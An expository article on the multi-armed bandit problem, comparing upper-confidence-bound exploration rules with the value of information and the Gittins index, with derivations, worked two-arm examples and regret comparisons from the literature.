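# Optimism and upper confidence bounds as approximations to the value of information

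## Two ways to decide whether an uncertain option is worth trying

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for agents that have to learn while they act. The agent gives each option the highest value that is plausible given the data so far, then chooses the option with the highest of these values. The value of information, an older idea from decision theory, is the expected improvement in later decisions from making an observation. Either idea can lead an agent to try an option that does not currently look best. Optimistic values take much less computation, and many learning algorithms use them where the value of information is what matters. How well they approximate it depends on the problem.

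### The bandit problem

The standard test case is a gambler choosing among several slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays random rewards around an unknown average. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a nickname for the slot machine. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, suggested a medical setting in which the arms are treatments of unknown efficacy and each pull treats the next patient to arrive.

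A pull earns a reward and improves the gambler's estimate of that arm. The better estimate is useful only for later pulls. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore conclude in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent should explore more in a longer game, because settling early on the wrong arm then loses more reward. The horizon is the number of future choices that can benefit from what the agent learns now.

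Theorists commonly measure play by its cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all trials compared with always choosing the best arm. Write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm, $\Delta_i$ for the gap between $\mu^*$ and the average of arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the agent pulls arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. The expected regret is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

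An arm whose average reward is 0.1 below the best arm's adds 20 to the total regret if it is pulled 200 times. This definition of regret treats the average rewards as fixed and needs no assumption about what the agent believed beforehand.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability distribution over the unknown averages, and each reward updates it to a posterior, the agent's distribution given the data so far. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior, taking into account everything the agent may learn along the way. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to compute it for arms whose rewards are either 1 or 0. Under a uniform prior, an arm with $w$ successes (rewards of 1) in $n$ pulls will succeed on the next pull with probability $(w+1)/(n+2)$. The counts of pulls and successes for each arm therefore summarize all that the agent knows. One can list every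 possible set of counts and work backwards from the last round, computing for each set the highest expected total reward over the remaining rounds.

The list soon becomes unmanageable. A game of 100 pulls has about 4.6 million possible sets of counts with two arms, and about $3\times10^{22}$ with ten. When the arms are independent and each pull of delay reduces a reward's value by a constant factor, a score called the Gittins index gives the optimal choice without listing the combined counts for all the arms. Few other problems have such a shortcut.

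### What an observation is worth

*Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, sets out how to price information. Howard's example is a construction company preparing a sealed bid for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. A spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. The most the company should pay is its expected profit with that knowledge minus its expected profit without it. If the company would enter the same bid whatever the spy reported, the report is worth nothing.

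The value of perfect information is the value of information when the observation reveals the unknown quantity exactly. Let $u(a,\theta)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the unknown quantity is $\theta$. In this notation the standard formula, as Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives it, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

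The agent learns $\theta$ before choosing in the first term, but must choose without knowing it in the second. A noisy observation of $\theta$ can never be worth more than this difference, because an agent that knows $\theta$ can do at least as well as one with only a noisy reading.

Free information also never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, although philosophers usually cite a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a compact proof, which multiplies the probability of each possible result of an experiment by the expected payoff of each available action given that result. An agent that waits for the result can choose the action with the largest product for each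 result, and its expected payoff is the sum of those products. An agent that chooses beforehand must use the same action for every result, and its expected payoff is the sum of that action's products. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and strictly larger unless a single action is best for every result that might occur.

The guarantee applies to the expected payoff, so a particular piece of true information can still leave a person worse off. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so the person stays in. Suppose a free report will reveal whether it is raining. If it is dry, going out is worth 10 on average, so the person goes out. If it is raining, the person stays in and gets 8. The report raises the expected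 payoff from 8 to 9⅓, so it is worth 1⅓. But if it is windy, the report leads the person to go out and get 6 instead of 8.

Skyrms states that the proof assumes the agent expects to update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. The experiment must also not spoil what it examines, as striking a match to check that it is dry would. The result depends on the theory of choice too, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which counts an action as evidence about the state of the world. The assumption that matters most for bandit problems is that the information is free. It fails there because an agent can observe an arm only by pulling it, so observing a different arm means giving up the reward from the best-looking one in that round.

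### One known arm and one uncertain arm

Suppose an agent knows that arm A gives an average reward of 0.5. Its posterior for arm B's average reward is normal with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Pulling B instead of A lowers the expected reward from that pull by 0.1.

B is nevertheless better than A with probability 0.31, and in those cases its average is 0.63 in expectation. An agent that knew B's average would switch to B in those cases and stay with A in all others. Its expected gain is 0.31 × 0.13, or about 0.040 in each round. The same figure comes from the formula for a normal posterior. With $\sigma=0.2$, a gap of 0.1 between the means and $z=0.1/\sigma=0.5$, the value of perfect information per round is

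$$\sigma\,[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))]=0.2\times(0.352-0.5\times0.309)\approx0.040,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

If one pull of B revealed its average exactly, the agent would lose 0.1 once and gain 0.040 in every later round. The total gain would be 0.079 over two later rounds, which is too little to justify the pull, and 0.119 over three, which is enough. Real pulls are worth less because their readings are noisy, so trying B requires at least three later rounds and may require more.

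### Optimism and its own justification

An optimistic agent would use a simpler rule for the same two arms. It would add a margin to its estimate of B and compare the sum, B's upper confidence bound, with A. If the margin is two standard deviations, the bound is 0.8, which is higher than A's 0.5, so the agent pulls B regardless of how many rounds are left.

Lai and Robbins brought this device into bandit theory. They proved that if a rule's regret grows more slowly than every power of the number of rounds, whatever the arms are, then its regret must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. They then built a rule that attains this lower bound. The rule considers the arms in rotation and compares each with a leader, the arm with the highest average among those it has sampled often. It samples the arm whose turn it is if that arm's upper confidence bound is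 at least as high as the leader's average, and otherwise it samples the leader. Lai later showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that a class of simple rules with upper confidence bounds is optimal in the limit of a long horizon by both the Bayesian and the frequentist standard.

The bounds of 1985 were hard to compute in general. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, offered a much simpler rule, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent pulls each arm once. From then on it pulls the arm with the largest value of

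$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward of arm $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ is the number of pulls of all arms together. The second term is an exploration bonus, an amount that the rule adds to an arm's estimated value because the agent has tried it little. After 100 rounds an arm with 10 pulls has a bonus of 0.96 and an arm with 50 pulls a bonus of 0.43. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and creeps up while the agent neglects it. Its form comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how far an average of bounded rewards is likely to stray. For a given number of pulls, the chance that the average falls short of the truth by the whole bonus is at most $t^{-4}$.

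Auer and colleagues prove that over $n$ rounds, the expected number of times UCB1 pulls an inferior arm with gap $\Delta$ is at most $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ plus a constant of about 4. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 11,000 pulls, or 1.1 per cent of the total, which limits the expected regret from that arm to about 1,100.

An agent should err on the high side because an underestimate can persist. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how this can happen to an agent that chooses by average reward alone. If the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls, the agent drops it, collects no more data on it and never discovers the mistake. If the agent instead overestimates an arm, it pulls the arm, sees disappointing rewards and lowers the estimate.

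Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, reduces the regret proofs for UCB1 and several related algorithms to one short argument. The argument assumes that, with high probability, the average of every arm $i$ stays within a radius $r_i$ of its true value through round $T$, and that this radius shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log T/m}$ after $m$ pulls of the arm. The agent picks the arm with the highest average plus radius.

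Consider an inferior arm. After a number of pulls of the order of $\log T/\Delta_i^2$, its radius is no more than a quarter of its gap. The average can exceed the truth by at most one radius, and the agent adds one more, so the upper bound of the arm is at most

$$\mu_i+2r_i\le\mu_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_i<\mu^*.$$

As long as the condition holds, the upper bound of the best arm is at least $\mu^*$, so the agent cannot choose the inferior arm again. Krishnamurthy's version of this step also requires the average of the best arm to lie within a quarter of the gap from its true mean. The condition does not guarantee this while the best arm has few pulls, but the requirement is unnecessary because the upper bound of the best arm is at least $\mu^*$ however wide its radius.

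Krishnamurthy sets the radii so that the condition fails with probability at most $1/T$. Since an arm can get at most $T$ pulls, these failures add at most one pull in expectation. Each inferior arm then adds regret equal to its gap times its number of pulls, which is of the order of $\log T/\Delta_i$, so the total regret grows logarithmically. The argument uses no prior and no estimate of what a pull is worth to later decisions. Krishnamurthy notes that it does not cover rewards that an adversary picks, or regret bounds that hold whatever the size of the gaps.

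### Why the two calculations often agree

The informal case for a link between the value of information and an upper confidence bound is that both grow with the chance that an option is much better than it looks. The value of perfect information about B adds up the amounts by which B might beat A, each weighted by its probability. An upper confidence bound for B is a high point in the upper tail of the same distribution. Both rise when the posterior is wider. As data accumulate, the value of information and the bound's margin above the mean shrink towards zero. The table keeps B's mean at 0.4 and A at 0.5 and varies only the agent's uncertainty about B.

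| Standard deviation of B | Upper bound for B (two standard deviations) | Value of perfect information, per later round | Later rounds needed to justify a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 236 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.008 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.115 | 1 |

The two measures rank the four cases in the same order, but from the first row to the last, the margin grows eightfold while the value of perfect information grows about 270-fold. An agent using this bound would pull B in each of the last three rows, no matter how few rounds remained.

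For these two arms one can make the link exact. With $n$ later rounds, the pull of B pays when $n$ times the value of perfect information exceeds the gap between the means. Dividing both sides by $\sigma$ leaves

$$n\,[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))]>z.$$

The left side falls as $z$ increases, so the condition holds whenever $z$ is below a threshold $k$ that depends only on $n$. Since $z$ is the gap in units of B's standard deviation, the rule is to pull B whenever its mean plus $k$ standard deviations exceeds 0.5. In this case, the value of information gives an upper confidence bound rule with multiplier $k$, which is 0.55 for three later rounds, 0.94 for ten, 1.7 for a hundred and 2.4 for a thousand. For very long horizons, $k$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, the same form as the bonus in UCB1.

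UCB1 uses the logarithm of the number of rounds already played, while the calculation above uses the logarithm of the number of rounds remaining. Under UCB1, the bonus for an arm the agent has stopped playing therefore keeps rising, and the agent may return to that arm in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns. An agent that follows the value of information explores less and less as the end approaches.

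### What a standard bonus leaves out

Like the horizon, noise affects the value of information but may not affect a standard bonus. Suppose that B's posterior stays the same but its payouts become more erratic. The next pull then shifts the agent's estimate less and is worth less, but a margin of two posterior standard deviations doesn't change. (The value of a single pull, if no more observations follow, is called the knowledge gradient.) UCB1's bonus depends only on pull counts and must be wide enough for the noisiest rewards possible between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues also tried UCB1-TUNED, which estimates each arm's variance from the data. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. It gives a noisier arm a larger bonus for the same number of pulls because that arm's average is less certain. Neither bonus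 includes a term for how much the agent would learn from the next pull.

The value of trying B also depends on the gap between B and A. If A yields 0.7 instead of 0.5, perfect information about B is worth 0.006 per round instead of 0.040, and pulling B gives up 0.3 in expected reward. The agent would then need 52 later rounds to justify the pull, instead of three. B's bonus is the same in both cases. An optimistic rule does compare B's score with A's, but this only shows whether B's bound is above A, not how much the agent stands to gain by finding out more about B.

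Trying one option can also give the agent information about another. If B and C are two doses of the same drug, the result of B also shifts the estimate for C, and the value of information includes the benefit of making better choices about C. The UCB1 bonus for B doesn't include this benefit, because it depends only on the number of pulls of B and the total number of rounds. In the extreme case, an action has zero reward but reveals which of the other actions is best. That action may be the most valuable first move if enough rounds remain, but an upper confidence bound gives an agent that knows the reward is zero no reason to choose it.

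## An uncertain arm and a patient player: where confidence bounds approach the optimal index

The Gittins index, the optimal score for independent arms with discounted rewards, is the arm's mean plus a bonus, like an upper confidence bound. The bonus is the value of information from the arm, so it is directly comparable to the margin in a confidence bound. The two approach each other as the player becomes more patient, but slowly, and even more slowly when rewards are noisy.

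### A tax on every pull

Write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives $t$ rounds from now is worth $\gamma^t$ today. One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after each round, so that $\gamma=0.99$ means a game of 100 rounds on average. All the later rounds together are worth

$$N=\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

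rounds at full value, which is 99 when $\gamma=0.99$. This number takes the place of the horizon. A patient player has a $\gamma$ close to 1 and a large $N$.

Suppose the player may pull a single uncertain arm but must pay a tax $\lambda$ for each pull. The player can stop at any time, and after that neither pays nor earns anything. The Gittins index is the highest tax at which the first pull is still worth making. If $\theta$ is the arm's unknown average and $\tau$ the number of pulls before the player stops, the index is

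$$\lambda_\gamma=\sup\Big\{\lambda:\ \sup_{\tau\ge1}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t(\theta-\lambda)\Big]\ge0\Big\}.$$

The stopping time $\tau$ can depend on the rewards so far, but not on future rewards. Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, also give an equivalent definition, in which the index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of pulls that any stopping rule achieves.

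A tax of $\lambda$ has the same effect as a second arm with a known reward of $\lambda$. Instead of stopping when the tax is too high, the player switches to the known arm for good. The index is the known reward at which the player is indifferent between the two arms. *Optimistic Gittins Indices* (Farias and Gutin, 2022) uses this version and lists exact indices for arms that pay 1 or 0. With a uniform prior, such an arm has a mean of 0.5, and its index is 0.703 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.761 for $\gamma=0.95$. At a tax of 0.7, a player with $\gamma=0.9$ expects to lose 0.2 on the first pull but still accepts, because the arm may turn out to pay more than the tax on average.

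If the player had to fix the number of pulls in advance, the highest acceptable tax would be the mean, since each pull would earn the mean minus the tax in expectation. The index exceeds the mean only because the player can react to what the pulls reveal, so the excess is the value of information, expressed as a tax per pull. Cserna, Petrik and colleagues (2017), in *Value Directed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits with Structured Priors*, split both the Gittins index and the UCB score into the expected reward of the next pull and an exploration bonus. For each index, they then construct a value function under which the bonus equals the expected gain in value from what one more pull reveals about the arm.

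### Why the highest index is optimal

The index theorem states that a player who always pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index maximises the expected discounted reward over an unlimited number of rounds. Its main conditions are that the arms are independent, a pull changes the player's knowledge of the pulled arm only, and the discount factor is constant. Baas and colleagues add the technical condition that the expected discounted sum of the rewards' absolute values is finite.

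*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) traces the first solution to Gittins and Jones in 1974 and explains that it matters in practice because it breaks a problem with many arms into separate problems with one arm each. In a game of 100 pulls, a single arm that pays 1 or 0 has only 5,151 possible combinations of success and failure counts.

Richard Weber's 1992 proof that the index policy is optimal uses the taxes. Each arm has its own tax, which starts at the arm's index and falls whenever the player would otherwise abandon the arm. No arm then offers an expected profit, so no policy can earn more in expected rewards than it pays in expected taxes. An arm's tax never rises and depends only on the pulls of that arm. A player who always pulls the arm with the highest tax therefore pays the largest taxes earliest, which maximizes their discounted total.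 This player also breaks even, because they never leave an arm while it is profitable. Their expected rewards then equal the largest possible total of taxes, so no policy can do better.

The proof needs independent arms, because otherwise pulling one arm could change the tax on another. It also needs a constant discount factor, so that a delay shrinks an arm's future rewards and taxes in the same proportion and leaves its index unchanged. With a fixed last round, a delay would also leave the player fewer rounds to use what they learn from the arm.

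Computing each index still requires solving a stopping problem, and the index has no simple formula. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) provides open software for normal rewards and for rewards of 0 or 1, and presents computation as no longer a barrier in those two cases.

### Russo's equivalence

A Bayesian version of the upper confidence bound scores an arm by a quantile of its posterior. The arm's true average exceeds the 0.99-quantile, for example, with probability 1 per cent. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, studies one such rule, Bayes-UCB, which in round $t$ uses the quantile of order $1-1/(t(\log t)^c)$ for some constant $c$. Kaufmann proves that a slight variant of this rule attains Lai and Robbins's lower bound on regret, including the constant, for a broad family of reward distributions and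 any prior density that is positive everywhere. Like the analysis of UCB1, the proof does not calculate how much a pull is worth.

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, supplies that connection for discounted rewards. Let an arm have normally distributed rewards, and let the player's belief about its average be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

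$$\lambda_\gamma=\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)+o(1)\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ is the $\gamma$-quantile of the standard normal distribution and $o(1)$ is an error that vanishes in the limit. For a patient player, the optimal score is close to a Bayesian upper confidence bound, and the discount factor itself sets the confidence level. Russo credits Chang and Lai, in a 1987 paper, with the first results of this kind. They approximated the stopping problem in continuous time and derived a long expansion of its solution, which few bandit researchers read. Russo counted one citation of it in 2018, against well over 200 for Lai and Robbins.

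Shifting and rescaling the rewards reduces the problem to an arm with prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaces the noise variance with its ratio to the prior variance. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference between $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ and $\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\gamma))}$ vanishes, so it is enough to show that the difference between the index and $\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\gamma))}$ vanishes too. Russo does this by considering one player with an unfair advantage and another who follows a crude plan.

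The player with the advantage learns $\theta$ exactly from a single pull. That pull costs $\lambda$ in expectation. Afterwards the player keeps pulling if $\theta$ exceeds the tax and stops if it does not. The expected total is

$$-\lambda+N\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-\lambda)^+\big],$$

where $(\theta-\lambda)^+$ is the excess of $\theta$ over $\lambda$, or zero if there is none. This player can afford at least as high a tax as one who sees only noisy rewards, so the highest tax that leaves the total non-negative is an upper limit on the index. For a standard normal $\theta$, the expected excess is $\varphi(\lambda)-\lambda(1-\Phi(\lambda))$, which is smaller than the density $\varphi(\lambda)$. An acceptable tax must therefore satisfy $N\varphi(\lambda)\ge\lambda$, or, after taking logarithms,

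$$\tfrac12\lambda^2+\ln\lambda\le\ln N-\ln\sqrt{2\pi}.$$

For large $N$ the term $\ln\lambda$ is small beside $\lambda^2$, which leaves $\lambda\le\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\gamma))}+o(1)$.

For the lower limit, the player pulls the arm $L$ times regardless of the results, then keeps pulling it forever if its posterior mean exceeds the tax and stops otherwise. The best strategy does at least as well as this one, so any tax at which this strategy at least breaks even is a lower limit on the index. The $L$ pulls cost at most $L\lambda$. $L$ must be large enough to remove nearly all the uncertainty about $\theta$, but small compared with the $N$ rounds that can benefit. Russo sets $L$ to the noise ratio times the square of $\ln(1/(1-\gamma))$, rounded up. With a noise ratio of 1 and $\gamma=0.999$, that is 48 pulls in a game of about 1,000 rounds.

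Neither of the plan's imperfections matters in the limit. The cost of exploring enters the formula for the affordable tax only through $\ln L$. The uncertainty remaining after $L$ pulls lowers the quantity under the square root by at most 2, while that quantity grows without bound. The lower bound is therefore also $\sqrt{2\ln(1/(1-\gamma))}+o(1)$, and the index lies between the lower and upper bounds.

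### How fast the error vanishes

The theorem gives no rate. The player who learns everything from one pull provides a way to measure it, since that player's bonus $z$, in standard deviations, solves

$$N\,[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))]=z.$$

This is the break-even condition for the two arms of the previous section, with $N$ in place of the number of later rounds. The table compares its solution with the quantile from Russo's theorem.

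| $N$ | Discount factor | Bonus if one pull reveals everything | Quantile $\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.94 | 1.34 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2.44 | 3.09 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.06 | 3.72 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 4.12 | 4.75 | 0.63 |

The difference grows before it shrinks. It is still 0.46 when $N$ is about $10^{23}$. As a share of the quantile it falls steadily, from 30 per cent in the first row to 13 per cent in the last. (For a very impatient player, with $\gamma$ below about two thirds, the quantile is the smaller of the two. At $\gamma=0.5$ it adds nothing to the mean, although information still has some value.)

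The quantile depends only on how likely the arm is to beat a given score, while the index also depends on how much the arm would beat it by and how much the player expects to lose on the first pull. Suppose $N=1{,}000$ and the tax equals the quantile, 3.09. The arm's average exceeds this tax with probability one in a thousand, and then typically by only about 0.3. On average, the player would lose 3.09 on the first pull and gain 0.28 over all later rounds. For the player to break even, the tax has to fall to 2.44, where the chance that the arm is better is about seven in a thousand. For large $N$ the difference between the two scores is roughly $2\ln z/z$, which shrinks slowly because $z$ grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of $N$.

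Noise widens the gap by lowering the index without changing the quantile. Farias and Gutin's indices for arms with rewards of 1 or 0 show the size of this effect. They list the exact index beside the index of a player who learns the arm's true success probability from one pull. All four cases below have a mean of 0.5, and each entry is the bonus, which is the index minus that mean.

| Discount factor | Data on the arm (uniform prior) | Exact bonus | Bonus if one pull reveals everything | Bonus from the $\gamma$-quantile |
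|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | 0.203 | 0.260 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.081 | 0.151 | 0.221 |
| 0.95 | none | 0.261 | 0.317 | 0.450 |
| 0.95 | 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.113 | 0.191 | 0.275 |

For $\gamma=0.9$, noise reduces the bonus by 22 per cent for an untried arm and by 46 per cent after six pulls. A seventh result changes the player's estimate much less than a first one does, so the assumption that one pull reveals the arm's value becomes less realistic as data accumulate. The quantile bonus is twice the exact bonus for the untried arm and 2.7 times as large after six pulls. Russo's theorem does not cover these arms because it is limited to normal rewards, and Russo leaves the extension to other distributions open.

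Russo warns that the equivalence holds only as the effective horizon grows, and that a player using an upper confidence bound can waste pulls when the noise is large relative to the horizon.

The theorem also holds the prior variance fixed while $\gamma$ approaches 1, but in play, uncertainty about an arm shrinks with every pull. After $n$ pulls, starting from a flat prior, the noise variance is $n$ times the posterior variance, so the exploration phase in Russo's proof has to be about $n$ times as long. For $\gamma=0.999$ and an arm already pulled 20 times, this phase takes roughly 950 more pulls, nearly the whole effective horizon. The proof therefore gives little assurance about arms that the player already knows fairly well.

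### When the game has a last round

Gittins's theorem and Russo's equivalence both concern discounted rewards, whereas cumulative regret over $T$ rounds weights every round equally. If the tax game is played without discounting and with at most $m$ rounds left, the highest acceptable tax is the finite-horizon Gittins index. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin showed in 1956 that this index gives the optimal policy when one arm is uncertain and the other is known. It no longer gives the optimal policy when both arms are uncertain.

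*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a two-round counterexample to the Bayes-optimality of the index strategy. The noise variance is 1. The first arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and its index is 0.195. The second has variance 1/2, and its index is its mean plus 0.113. If the second arm's mean is 0.1, it has the higher index, 0.213. Yet the expected total reward is 0.335 when starting with the first arm and 0.318 when starting with the second. Trying the first arm gives more information, but the player can use it only if they try that arm in the first round. The index player starts with the second arm whenever its mean is above 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal player does so only when it is above 0.116.

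The loss is small in practice. Kaufmann simulated two arms with rewards of 1 or 0 for up to 70 rounds and found that the index policy's average regret was very close to the optimum. Lattimore could barely distinguish the two policies over 2,000 rounds with normally distributed rewards.

Lattimore also proves how large the finite-horizon bonus is. For normal rewards with noise variance 1, it equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln\beta}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the posterior variance of the arm and $\beta$ satisfies

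$$c\,\min\Big\{\frac{m}{\ln^{3/2}m},\ \frac{m\sigma^2}{\ln^{1/2}(m\sigma^2)}\Big\}\ \le\ \beta\ \le\ \frac{m}{\ln^{3/2}m}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, and any logarithm below 1 is replaced by 1. The upper limit matches the calculation for the player who learns everything at once. The exponent of three halves arises for the same reasons as the gap in the first table. Successes are both rare and small, and the first pull has a large expected loss.

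The noise enters through the product $m\sigma^2$. After $n$ pulls from a flat prior, $\sigma^2=1/n$, so the product is $m/n$. An arm with 100 pulls needs about 100 more before its variance halves, so 1,000 remaining rounds contain only about ten blocks of that length. Lattimore turns the lower limit into a practical approximation by setting $c$ to 1/4. With 1,000 rounds left, the bonus is then 2.3 posterior standard deviations for an arm with one pull, 2.2 after 10 pulls and 1.0 after 100. A fixed quantile would give the same multiple in all three cases.

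Kaufmann reaches a similar formula from approximations that Burnetas and Katehakis published in 2003. For normal rewards with variance 1 and a long time still to play, the finite-horizon index of an arm with average $\hat\mu$ after $n$ pulls is roughly

$$\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{T-t}{n}}.$$

UCB1 has $\ln t$ where this formula has $\ln((T-t)/n)$. As with the two arms of the previous section, the formula uses the number of rounds remaining instead of the number already played. Here it also divides that number by the arm's own pull count, which reduces the logarithm.

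Kaufmann includes the correction for the pull count in two confidence bound rules. Apart from a small additional term, one uses $\ln(T/n)$ for a known horizon and the other uses $\ln(t/n)$ for an unknown one. Both rules attain Lai and Robbins's lower bound, as does Bayes-UCB, so that standard does not distinguish among the three.

The rules differ when one averages regret over the prior. For $K$ arms that pay 1 or 0 and a uniform prior, the average regret of any policy must eventually grow at least as fast as $\frac{K-1}{K+1}\ln^2T$. In Kaufmann's simulations of 5 to 20 arms over 20,000 rounds, the regret of the two corrected rules grew at about this rate, while that of Bayes-UCB grew faster. A likely reason is that a random draw of arms often includes two that are nearly equal. The player then pulls the slightly worse arm so often that $n$ is no longer negligible beside $T$, and the correction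 for $n$ matters.

A smaller bonus also raises the chance of dropping the best arm for good. For the finite-horizon index policy with a flat prior, this chance over $T$ rounds appears to be of order $\ln T/T$, compared with $1/T$ for UCB. Lattimore nevertheless proves that this policy has regret of the same order as UCB, proportional to $\ln T/\Delta_i$ for each inferior arm, although the constant in the result is not the best possible. For other normal priors, Lattimore proves only a result in the limit of long horizons, and a prior that wrongly favours one arm can cause high regret for a long time before that limit applies.

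Lattimore also shows that, with two arms, whenever the Bayes-optimal policy selects an arm, that arm's posterior mean plus a margin of the form $\sqrt{2c\sigma^2\ln T}$ is at least as high as the other arm's finite-horizon index. The policy, which computes the exact value of every possible future, therefore never picks an arm that looks poor on an optimistic estimate, and the same regret guarantees follow for it.

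### Optimistic Gittins indices

A player who wants to minimise regret cannot simply use the discounted index with a fixed $\gamma$. Farias and Gutin prove that for any fixed discount factor, there are arms for which regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, one arm is known to yield 0.5, and the other yields 1 or 0 and has a uniform prior. In their table of exact indices, the uncertain arm's index after two failures is 0.380, so the player switches to the known arm and never returns. If the uncertain arm's true success rate is 80 per cent, this happens with a probability of at least 4 per cent, and the player then loses 0.3 in every remaining round. A discounted player accepts that risk because distant rounds have almost no weight.

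Farias and Gutin's remedy is to let the discount factor rise with time, as $\gamma_t=1-1/t$. In round $t$ the player then behaves as if about as many rounds remained as have already passed. To save computation, they also replace the exact index with an optimistic one. The player looks ahead at most $K$ pulls, after which the true average of the arm comes to light. With $K=1$, this is the player from the upper half of Russo's proof, and the index is the value of $\lambda$ that solves

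$$\lambda=\mathbb{E}[\theta]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda-\theta)^+\big].$$

A few steps of a standard root-finding method are enough to compute the upper confidence bound. Its margin comes from a value-of-information calculation with one simplifying assumption about how fast the player learns. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the approximation error is around 15 per cent with $K=1$ and around 4 per cent with $K=3$.

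In their 2016 conference paper *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, Gutin and Farias proved that the rule with $K=1$ attains Lai and Robbins's lower bound for rewards of 1 or 0 and a uniform prior. The 2022 version, which has the same title, extends the proof to every finite $K$. The rule does not require knowing the horizon in advance. It remains a conjecture in the later paper that the exact Gittins index with the same rising discount factor attains the bound.

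Farias and Gutin ran 1,000 trials of 1,000 rounds each, with ten arms drawn at random from the prior. They set $\gamma_t=1-1/(100+t)$. Their comparison includes Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, and information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from a pull against the information it yields.

| Rule | Mean regret, normal rewards | Mean regret, rewards of 1 or 0 | Computing time per trial, rewards of 1 or 0 |
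|---|---|---|---|
| Gittins index (approximate for normal rewards) | 47.6 | 17.5 | hours |
| Optimistic index, $K=1$ | 49.2 | 18.1 | 0.19 s |
| Information-directed sampling | 55.8 | 19.0 | 8.11 s |
| Bayes-UCB | 60.3 | 22.7 | 0.05 s |
| Thompson sampling | 67.4 | 27.4 | 0.01 s |

The difference between the optimistic index and the Gittins index is within sampling error in both columns. The optimistic index has 18 to 20 per cent less regret than Bayes-UCB, which uses a posterior quantile instead of a value-of-information calculation. The gap was still clear in a longer test with 100 arms and a million rounds, where mean regret was 287 for the optimistic index, 348 for Thompson sampling and 381 for Bayes-UCB.

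Farias and Gutin also tried Brezzi and Lai's closed-form approximation to the Gittins index. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* explains that this approximation rests partly on Chang and Lai's expansion for patient players. With the same rising discount factor, its regret was 58.5 for normal rewards and 23.5 for rewards of 1 or 0, about the same as Bayes-UCB's. So a formula that is accurate for very patient players can lose much of its advantage in a run of 1,000 rounds.

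Their last test varied the horizon the player assumes. With a fixed discount factor that matched the true horizon of 1,000 rounds, the optimistic index had a mean regret of 49.6 for normal rewards and 16.5 for rewards of 1 or 0. Assuming a horizon ten times too short or too long raised these figures by 13 to 22 per cent. The bonus grows only with the square root of a logarithm, so a tenfold error in the horizon changes it by less than a third for a new arm. A player who ignored the value of information and always pulled the arm with the highest mean had regrets of 167.2 and 56.3, more than three times those of the index with the matching discount factor.

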